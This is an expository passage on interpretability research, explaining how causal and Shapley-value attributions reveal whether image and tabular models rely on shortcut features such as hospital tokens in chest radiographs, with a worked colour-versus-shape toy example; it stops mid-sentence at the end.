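# Causal Explanations of Which Features a Model Relies On, and Whether They Improve Robustness

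## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A causal explanation of a model's prediction identifies which properties of the input would change the prediction if altered. Researchers often want such explanations in order to make models more robust. If developers can see that a model depends on the wrong feature, the argument goes, they can fix the model before it is used in conditions where that feature no longer predicts the right answer. Judging that argument requires a definition of "depends on", some causal vocabulary and a small worked example.

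Here, a model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a chest radiograph or a row of a table, and returns a prediction, which may be a plain answer or a probability. The outcome is the real-world quantity the prediction should match, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A feature is a property of the input. It can be a column in the table, a word, a patch of the image, or something a person would name, like the colour of an object. Training adjusts the function until its predictions fit the known outcomes in the training data. Ordinary training does not distinguish features that are causally related to the outcome from features that are only correlated with it.

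### A shortcut in chest radiographs

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Because of this gap, ranking the images by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, predicts pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image indicated the hospital, as did most other regions of the image.

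The pneumonia network that learned from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. That drop alone doesn't prove much, because Indiana's patients differ in many ways. So the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Making the hospital a more useful clue to pneumonia therefore raised the network's score on images from the two hospitals and lowered its score on images from Indiana.

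A shortcut, also called a spurious feature, predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that fails under a distribution shift, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that is vulnerable to adversarial tampering. The first definition bears most directly on robustness. A feature can meet one definition but not another, as the case of chest drains below shows.

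A model may also be able to detect a shortcut without using it. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues could identify the scanner model from a hip radiograph with an AUC of 1.00. Their fracture detector had an AUC of 0.78, but this fell to 0.52, no better than guessing, on test images chosen so that fractures were equally common across patient and hospital variables. In a similar check that matched on fewer variables, another group's fracture detector stayed at 0.99.

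### Causes, confounders and colliders

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) borrow a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in *Causal Machine Learning*. The season influences how long a farmer runs the lawn sprinkler and how much it rains. The sprinkler and the rain both make the pavement slippery.

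The season is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. If summers are dry and sprinklers run mostly in summer, a running sprinkler is a sign that it isn't raining, even though sprinklers don't affect the weather.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. If a farmer turns the sprinkler on regardless of the month, the season no longer affects the sprinkler, and we remove the arrow from season to sprinkler. When the sprinkler depends on the season, seeing it on lowers the probability of rain, but P(rain | do(sprinkler = on)) is the ordinary probability of rain over the year.

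The slippery pavement is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Holding a collider fixed makes its causes correlate. For example, if the pavement is slippery and the sprinkler has been off, it probably rained. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which diabetes and breakfast both raise blood glucose. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for part of the reading. This correlation is not evidence that breakfast protects against diabetes.

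In the radiographs, the hospital is a confounder. It determines which token appears in the corner and, through the patients it admits, how likely pneumonia is. Pasting a Mount Sinai token onto an NIH image would not change whether the patient has pneumonia, but it might well change the model's prediction. Whether the model relies on the token depends only on that effect on the prediction.

### A model that follows colour

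Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a toy problem out of coloured handwritten digits, and a stripped-down version of it is enough to work everything out by hand. Each image shows a circle or a square, in red or green, and carries a label, yes or no. The shape determines the label, with some noise: a circle gets "yes" 75% of the time and a square gets "no" 75% of the time. The label then determines the colour: a "yes" image comes out red 90% of the time and a "no" image comes out green 90% of the time. Both labels are equally common. The causal graph is

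shape → label → colour.

What is the best prediction from shape and colour together? A circle alone makes the odds of "yes" 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. Red is nine times as likely under "yes" as under "no" (0.9 against 0.1). Once the label is known, shape carries no further information about colour, so the two factors multiply, and a red circle has odds of 27 to 1. In logarithms the factors add. Write s = +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and c = +1 for red and −1 for green:

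$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid s,c)}{P(\text{no}\mid s,c)} = s\,\ln 3 + c\,\ln 9$$

Since ln 9 (about 2.20) is twice ln 3 (about 1.10), colour always decides the sign.

| Image | Share of the data | Probability of "yes" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 35% | 0.96 | yes |
| Red square | 15% | 0.75 | yes |
| Green circle | 15% | 0.25 | no |
| Green square | 35% | 0.04 | no |

The best yes-or-no rule on the training data is therefore to answer "yes" to red and "no" to green, which is right 90% of the time. We call this rule the colour model. A rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, and the best rule that uses both features does no better than 90%, because it gives the same answers as colour alone. Any training procedure that rewards accuracy on these data should arrive at the colour model, so learning it is not a failure of training. But its accuracy will change if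 the link between label and colour changes.

Real networks can rely too much on a weaker feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when two features correlate, some reliance on the weaker one can be statistically optimal, so it measures how far a trained network exceeds that optimum. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). In one setting, the better feature matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut matched it 85% of the time, but the researchers amplified the shortcut's signal 64-fold. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it.

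### Reliance as an intervention on the input

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its output. The colour model relies on colour because repainting a red circle green changes its answer from "yes" to "no", and repainting any of the other three images also changes its answer. It does not rely on shape because replacing the circle with a square of the same colour doesn't change the answer.

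The intervention changes the image that goes into the model. It leaves the label unchanged, because the arrow runs from label to colour. An intervention is necessary because the model's answers alone can mislead. The colour model answers "yes" on 70% of circles and 30% of squares, so someone who only tabulated its answers might decide that shape matters. The difference arises because circles in the data are mostly red.

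Under this definition, whether a model relies on a feature depends on what counts as its output. If the model returned the probabilities in the table instead of a yes or no, changing a red circle to a red square would lower its output from 0.96 to 0.75, and the model would rely on both features.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used the same idea to measure reliance. They trained models on hand radiographs in which a hospital tag marked one age group. They then pasted the tag into untagged images that the model had assigned to other groups and counted how often the prediction changed to the tagged group. They treated a model as reliant on the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. The colour model would score 100% on this test with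 red paint in place of the tag.

A well-known experiment showed networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and the networks mostly classified them by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this test shows which feature prevails when the two conflict, not how much the model needs either one. They instead removed features one at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. The probability model above shows how both results can hold at once, because its output follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict, but shape still affects the output. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026)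 points out, however, that smoothing and shuffling may not remove comparable amounts of useful information.

Attention is an even weaker guide to what a model relies on. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head (a component that weights some parts of an image over others) that gave more weight to the corner text than to the lungs in 62% of 200 chest radiographs. Switching the head off in a diagnostic model changed 5% of the predictions, and predictions changed no more often on the images where the head had given the corner more weight than on the others. They infer that other components carry the same information, but the result would be the same if the diagnostic model didn't use the text at all. Erasing the text and comparing the diagnoses would test this directly.

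The definition requires changing a feature alone, which is easy for the color of a shape but hard for fluid in a lung. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest radiographs, and found that current diagnostic models also raised their predictions for other diseases. Much of this is probably reliance on the wrong disease, but some of the models may have detected findings that were present in the images. For most conditions other than an enlarged heart, radiologists who inspected the edited images also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of them.

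### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. For images, the scores usually form a heat map. One such map in *Mask of Truth* highlights a pacemaker in an image for which a model predicted an enlarged heart.

Many attribution methods build on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Imagine revealing the features of an input to the model one after another. Each time, note how much the prediction moves when the feature of interest appears. Its Shapley value is the average of these movements over all the orders in which the features could appear. In symbols, with F the set of all n features and v(T) the expected prediction when only the features in the set T are known:

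$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before feature j. With two features there are only two orders, so the value for colour is

$$\phi_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{\text{colour}\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{\text{shape},\text{colour}\}) - v(\{\text{shape}\})\bigr]$$

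The scores always add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one. For the colour model on a red circle, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, that difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. How it is divided between shape and colour depends on how v fills in the features not yet revealed, since the model needs a complete input. Observational attribution fills in values that usually accompany the known ones, which gives shape part of the credit. Shape gets none under interventional attribution, which draws the missing values from their overall distribution regardless of the known ones.

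### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds up under a stated change. Three changes dominate the literature.

One is a move to a new domain, such as another hospital. Besides the pneumonia networks, examples include the COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), which looked accurate but failed in new hospitals.

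Another is a change of focus from the average case to a rare subgroup. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a detector of collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images that show a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Their own, more recent model has a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the patients who still need the diagnosis are those without one. This shortcut could still work at another hospital, since doctors there also drain collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise and still be of little clinical use.

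The remaining kind concerns adversarial perturbations, which are small changes an attacker makes to an input to cause an error. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, altering one pixel can be enough to make an image classifier fail. Because the attacker tailors the change to the model, good results across many hospitals and patient groups are a poor guide to how the model will perform under attack.

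## Attribution by observation and attribution by intervention

Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features not yet revealed when computing a Shapley value. This choice determines whether a feature the model ignores can still receive credit for a prediction.

### Two ways to drop a feature

Suppose the data sit in a table with one row per image, and the only known fact is that the shape is a circle. Observational attribution keeps the rows that contain circles and averages the model's output over them. Interventional attribution keeps every row, overwrites the shape with "circle" and averages over the whole table. With T for the set of known features, the two averages are

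$$v_{\text{obs}}(T)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\mid X_T=x_T\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{int}}(T)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\bigr]$$

Here f is the model, x_T contains the actual values of the known features, and X with the barred T stands for the remaining features, which vary at random. Many papers call the first version "conditional" and the second "marginal". The two give the same result when features are independent, but real features rarely are.

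The second formula samples the missing features together, one row at a time, which preserves the correlations among them but loses their link to the known features. A cruder variant samples each missing feature separately. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), this variant is simpler to compute but produces more impossible combinations of feature values, although analysts rated it the clearest.

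The dispute grew out of SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Their paper defined the values by the first formula. Because that formula is hard to compute, they approximated it by the second, assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) objected that the approximation needed no improvement because it was already the right quantity.

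### Why the second average is an intervention

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the numbers the model receives as inputs. Normally the inputs copy the true features. For the toy images, the true shape determines the shape input, the true colour determines the colour input, and the two inputs determine the output. The true shape and colour are correlated, so the two inputs are too.

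Now set the shape input to "circle" by hand. This cuts the arrow from the true shape to the shape input and touches nothing else. The colour input still copies the true colour, which is red half the time, as in the data as a whole. The same reasoning holds for any set of inputs T. The inputs outside T keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is the average of f over that distribution:

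$$\mathbb{E}[\text{output}\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\bigr]=v_{\text{int}}(T)$$

Observing that an image contains a circle is different from setting its shape to a circle. Of the images that contain circles, 70% are red, so the observational average mixes the effect of the shape input with that of the colour input.

The derivation assumes only that a model's inputs cause its output, which is true of any model by construction. It doesn't require knowing whether shape affects colour in the world. However, the result describes only the model, not the world. In an example from *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), raising ice-cream sales in the input raises the predicted number of drownings.

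### Credit for an input the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues' main example has two inputs that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns the first input and ignores the second.

With nothing known, the expected output is 1/2. With x₁ known, it is x₁ under either method. The methods part when only x₂ is known. By observation, x₂ reveals x₁, so the expected output is x₂, which equals x₁. By intervention, setting x₂ reveals nothing about x₁, and the expected output stays at 1/2. With both known, it is x₁ again. Averaging over the two orders gives the unused input

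$$\phi_2^{\text{obs}}=\tfrac12\bigl(x_1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\frac{x_1}{2}-\frac14$$

$$\phi_2^{\text{int}}=\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=0$$

When both inputs are 1, observation gives the unused input 1/4. The input that determines the output also gets 1/4.

This does not violate the rule, one of those that define the Shapley value, that a player who adds nothing to any team gets nothing. The rule applies to v, not f, and under observation x₂ adds to v because knowing x₂ helps predict the output.

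The colour model from the previous section, which ignores shape, works the same way with a weaker correlation. Consider a red circle, where both features point to "yes" (counted as 1):

| Known features | Expected output by observation | Expected output by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape (circle) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Colour (red) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Attribution by observation gives shape ½(0.7 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.1 and colour ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.7) = 0.4. Attribution by intervention gives shape 0 and colour ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Both pairs add up to 0.5, as Shapley values for this prediction must. A developer checking for a shortcut with the observational values would see a fifth of the credit go to shape, the feature she hoped the model was using. Observational attribution could likewise make a pneumonia detector that used only the hospital's metal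 token seem to rely partly on the lungs.

A formula in Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows where the 0.1 comes from. For a linear model of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the observational value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\bigr)$$

where the β's are the model's coefficients. The colour model fits this form. With shape and colour coded as +1 or −1, its coefficient is 0 for shape and 0.5 for colour, and the correlation between the two is 0.4. Shape therefore gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and all of it comes from the correlation.

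That is awkward for anyone who cares about distribution shift. Suppose the link between label and colour reverses, so that "yes" images are now mostly green. The correlation becomes −0.4, and the observational values for the same model and the same red circle become −0.1 for shape and 0.6 for colour. The interventional values stay at 0 and 0.5. (They aren't immune to every shift. If red became more common overall, the average prediction would rise and colour would get less credit for a "yes".)

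Rozenfeld also argues that observational attribution builds in false causal assumptions. With two features, it equals the average of two calculations, one assuming that shape causes colour and the other that colour causes shape. For the red circle, shape gets 0.2 in the first calculation, because circles tend to be red, and 0 in the second. Only the first assumption is true in the toy data, and Shapley variants that use a causal graph of the world could keep the first calculation and drop the second. Rozenfeld concludes that the observational version is fundamentally flawed when features correlate.

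Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it is weaker than their argument. They computed both kinds of value for linear models, on simulated data and on readings from smartphone sensors, and compared them with a "correct" attribution, which they defined as the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean. The interventional values had smaller errors. But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that this "correct" attribution is itself the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the software computes interventional values accurately, but they can't show that these are the right values to use.

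### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think the right number depends on the question. People who want an explanation that is "true to the model" are asking what this particular function does with its inputs, while those who want one that is "true to the data" are asking which features carry information, whether or not the model uses them.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts death within five years, based on health-survey data from 25,535 people. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional attribution gives BMI no credit. Observational attribution gives it some, because BMI correlates with inputs the model uses. They suggest that if a bank removes a sensitive feature such as race from its model, observational attribution could show that the model is reconstructing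 it from other columns. They concede that a plain correlation analysis could do so as well.

They argue for intervention using the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the LendingClub website and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value. They then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. This result is close to inevitable, since the test measures how the model responds when someone changes its inputs, but that response is also what the applicant wants to know.

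The case for observation comes from biology. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear method that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. It could therefore drop a gene that affected the response and keep a correlated one instead. Observational values give some credit to the dropped genes, and ranking by these values recovered more of the 40.

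Even in this case, interventional values worked about as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear method that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the observational values for the lasso took six hours. Chen and colleagues consider explanations that are true to the model the best choice for most applications of explainable AI. Such explanations are clearly the right kind for finding out whether a model relies on a shortcut.

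### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional attribution is that it runs the model on inputs that don't exist. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they hold a driver's licence. Combining the age from one row with the licence status from another will eventually produce a licensed driver under 16. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output may not be sensible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes this output as extrapolation.

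Janzing and colleagues' own example has this problem in a pure form. Since the two inputs are always equal, the models x₁, x₂ and x₁ × x₂ give identical predictions on all data that could ever arise. When both inputs are 1, the two kinds of attribution treat these models as follows:

| Model | Credit for x₁ and x₂ by observation | Credit for x₁ and x₂ by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
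| x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Only intervention tells the first two models apart, and it does so by querying the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the extrapolation a drawback when the question is which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. Robustness is a different question, because a distribution shift can make an unrealistic input real. If every pneumonia patient in the training data came from one hospital, a sick lung without that hospital's token would be unrealistic until the model moved to a new hospital. A developer needs to know how the model behaves on such an image. The objection still applies to combinations that no change of conditions could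 produce, such as the licensed child. It doesn't apply to the toy images, since every combination of shape and colour occurs in the data.

Rozenfeld regards the extrapolation as a practical problem that people can at least partly fix. One way is to fill in the missing features with samples from a generative model, so that the completed input looks realistic. Sarpong and Commey point out that someone must then validate the generative model too. Filling in features this way also brings back the dependence on correlations that intervention was meant to remove. A developer can also mislead methods that query a model on unrealistic inputs, by building the model to behave differently on those inputs than on real ones.

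Near-duplicate features are a problem for both kinds of attribution. Training may produce a model that uses either feature, and an explanation that is true to one model will be wrong about a model that uses the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, and that switching versions of SHAP doesn't help. In one experiment, the order of two features with slightly different effects flipped at a rate of 0.34 with SHAP's interventional mode and 0.48 with another mode, where 0.5 is chance. So an attribution that shows no reliance on a shortcut is evidence about the model it came from, and a developer who retrains has to check again.

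### Where gradients, LIME and SHAP fall

Most popular tools turn out to be interventional, at least by default. Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by the choices built into them, including what each method substitutes for an absent feature. Their classification makes it possible to place the common ones:

| Method | What happens to the inputs | Kind of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One input moves by a tiny amount and the others keep their actual values | Interventional, but only for tiny changes |
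| Integrated Gradients | All inputs move together from a reference input to the actual one, and the method adds up the slopes along the way | Interventional, relative to one reference |
| Occlusion | A fixed patch covers part of an image | Interventional |
| LIME | Random subsets of features change, and a simple linear model summarises how the output responds | Usually interventional |
| KernelSHAP | As LIME, but with weights that yield Shapley values | Interventional by default |
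| TreeSHAP | Missing features come from a reference dataset, or from averages along the branches of the model's decision trees | Interventional in the first case, roughly observational in the second |

TreeSHAP is the method most likely to cause confusion, because the same software computes both kinds of value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases compute the interventional kind by default. Sarpong and Commey call gradient methods "associational". They are concerned with effects that require assumptions about how the data were generated, whereas the table describes only what happens to the model's inputs.

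An interventional method can still be uninformative. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, because the curve has levelled off there. A developer who relied on the gradient would conclude that the feature hardly matters. Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993.

The method needs a reference input, and the attribution depends on which one the user picks. For the model x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), a reference of (0, 0) splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. A reference of (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂, since x₂ is then the only input that changes. Both answers are valid because they compare the same prediction with different alternatives.

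### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

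The theorems concern what a user can infer from such a score about the model's behaviour near a given input, such as whether a small change to a feature would alter the output. In the worst case, the user can do no better than guess. Formally, for any rule that turns the score into a verdict,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that the rule detects, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the rule correctly identifies. Both figures are for the model on which the rule does worst. Guessing by coin toss would give sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1 on average.

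A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and consider an input where it is 0. By completeness, the score is the model's output at 0 minus its average output. If the model simply returns the feature, both are 0, so the score is 0 even though any change to the feature changes the output. Suppose instead that the model returns 0 whenever the feature is within 0.2 of 0, and that its output falls linearly on both sides of that range, at a rate of 3.125 per unit, which makes the average −1. The score is then 1, even though small changes to the feature have no effect. In general, one can fix any behaviour near the input and still give the score any desired value by changing the model's outputs elsewhere.

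This is possible if the reference data include some values outside the neighbourhood in question, which they nearly always do, and if the set of models under consideration is flexible enough to contain the bent ones, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The proofs also assume continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that they extend to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorems do not cover the toy images, because those have only two shapes and two colours.

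The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues therefore applies to interventional Shapley values, the version of SHAP they analyse. It doesn't cover the observational version, which isn't linear in the required sense. The colour model, for example, contains no function of shape, yet shape still gets an attribution of 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for the observational version but leave them to future work.

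If a model ignores a feature everywhere, the feature's interventional value is still guaranteed to be 0 when computed exactly. A nonzero exact value therefore proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere, though perhaps only far from the input in question or on inputs that never occur. However, a value of 0 doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. Someone looking for shortcuts would much rather have that guarantee, because the more serious error is to miss a feature that the model relies on.

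A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and varied one feature at a time to measure how the output responded. They then tested whether attribution scores could predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, presumably because both questions concern small changes. No method did well on the images, but each feature there was a single pixel, which is a poor stand-in for a hospital tag. The image results are therefore little evidence of whether a heat map would highlight a tag.

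One solution is to know something about the model in advance. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) counts an explanation as informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less complex than the original set of candidates. By this standard, SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. This doesn't help much with large neural networks, the models people most want explained.

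The other option is to skip the score and intervene directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated queries can detect sensitivity to a feature as reliably as the user likes, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. In their example of a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 queries find more than 90% of the models that respond to it, with no false alarms. The test with pasted hospital tags in the previous section needed far fewer queries, because the researchers already knew what the tag looked like and only had to compare each image with and without it.

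## Causes of the prediction and causes of the outcome

Comparing a model's predictions for each image with and without a hospital tag shows whether the model relies on the tag, but not whether the tag affects the disease or how the model came to use the tag. All three are causal questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another.

### Three causal questions about one feature

For any feature, one can ask whether changing it would change the model's output, whether changing it in the world would change the outcome, and what in the training data led the model to use it. For the toy images, where shape influences the label and the label influences colour, the colour model gives these answers:

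| Question | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing it alone change the model's answer? | Yes | No |
| Would changing it in the world change the label? | No | Yes, the chance of "yes" is 75% for a circle and 25% for a square |
| What in the training data led the model to use or ignore it? | It matched the label 90% of the time | It matched the label only 75% of the time |

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define precisely what it means for a feature to be irrelevant in different senses. Feature j is irrelevant to the model f if some function g of the other features gives the same output everywhere:

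$$f(x)=g(x_{-j})\quad\text{for all }x$$

It is irrelevant to the outcome Y if setting it to one value or another makes no difference to Y:

$$P(Y\mid do(X_j=a))=P(Y\mid do(X_j=b))\quad\text{for all }a,b$$

Shape meets the first definition and fails the second, while colour does the reverse.

Researchers who use these tools often treat findings about the model as findings about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes this in business research, where researchers turn statements about how predictions vary with a feature into statements about how the outcome does. The inference is sometimes legitimate. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), a partial dependence plot, which shows a model's average output as one feature varies, can represent the feature's average effect on the outcome if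 the model performs well and the remaining features are a valid adjustment set. The second condition roughly means that holding those features fixed removes any non-causal link between the feature and the outcome. The colour model is right 90% of the time, and its plot climbs from 0 for green to 1 for red, but colour has no effect on the label. Shape is not a valid adjustment set here, because the label still determines the colour when shape is held fixed.

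### Changing the training data to find out why

Saying that the model relies on colour doesn't explain why it does, and neither does the fact that colour has no influence on the label. If colour matched the label 60% of the time, it would still have no influence on the label, but the best rule would be to follow shape.

To test this explanation, one could repaint the training images so that colour matches the label 60% of the time, keep the shapes and labels as they are, and train a new model. Colour would then give odds of only 1.5 to 1, against 3 to 1 for shape, so the new model should follow shape. If it still followed colour, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. One could also leave colour at 90% and make shape match the label 95% of the time. The model should again follow shape, because its reliance on colour depends on how reliable colour is compared with shape.

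Raskutti and colleagues measure this advantage, a feature's value for prediction, by how much the best achievable loss rises without the feature. If the loss is the error rate, removing colour raises it by 15 percentage points and removing shape leaves it unchanged. If training rewards accurate probabilities instead, removing shape also raises the loss. The measure depends on the data, the loss and the set of candidate models, so a change to any of them could change which features a model learns to use.

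Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, ran this kind of experiment with texture in place of colour. They took small photographs of objects in ten classes, assigned each class a texture and laid a texture over every photograph. They varied how often the texture matched the object's class during training. They then tested the networks on photographs where the two conflicted:

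| How often texture matched the class in training | Classified by object | Classified by texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only the rate at which texture matched class differed between these conditions, so it caused the difference in how much the networks relied on texture. Degrading the photographs did not have the same effect as breaking the correlation, since the networks still went by texture 98.1% of the time when the texture of the degraded photographs always matched the class.

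These networks recognised the objects poorly even when texture was useless, which probably increased their reliance on texture. Park and colleagues also fitted simple classifiers on top of fixed image representations, mostly from pretrained networks. These classifiers recognised 56.9% of the objects when texture was useless, and at a 75% match rate they followed texture only 29.3% of the time. So a model's reliance on a shortcut also depends on how well it can use the alternative.

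Later training also affects how much a network relies on texture. The team trained the whole networks further on photographs with a highly predictive texture. After one pass through the data, even the networks that had started at a 10% match rate classified by texture 82.7% of the time, and after 48 passes all of them always did.

Which features a model uses depends on more than how well each one correlates with the label. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colours each carried information about the label. The network relied more on the larger object's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. A full explanation of why a model uses a feature may therefore need to include how much of the image the feature fills, which can be tested by shrinking the feature and retraining the model.

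*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of this procedure for language models. The researcher picks test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, finds training documents that might be responsible, edits them, and retrains the model. If the hypothesis is that a model gives Paris as the capital of France because "Paris" and "France" occur together in the training data, the edit separates the two words. To reduce computation, the retraining starts from a saved intermediate version of the model and covers only one stretch of the data. If the behaviour changes, the edited property was a cause, but there may be others, as there were in the paper's case studies on factual knowledge and gender bias.

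### When changing one feature changes others

The definition of reliance changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. In the world, other features may respond. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, give an example in which parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' salaries S. Leaving out the noise, their equations are

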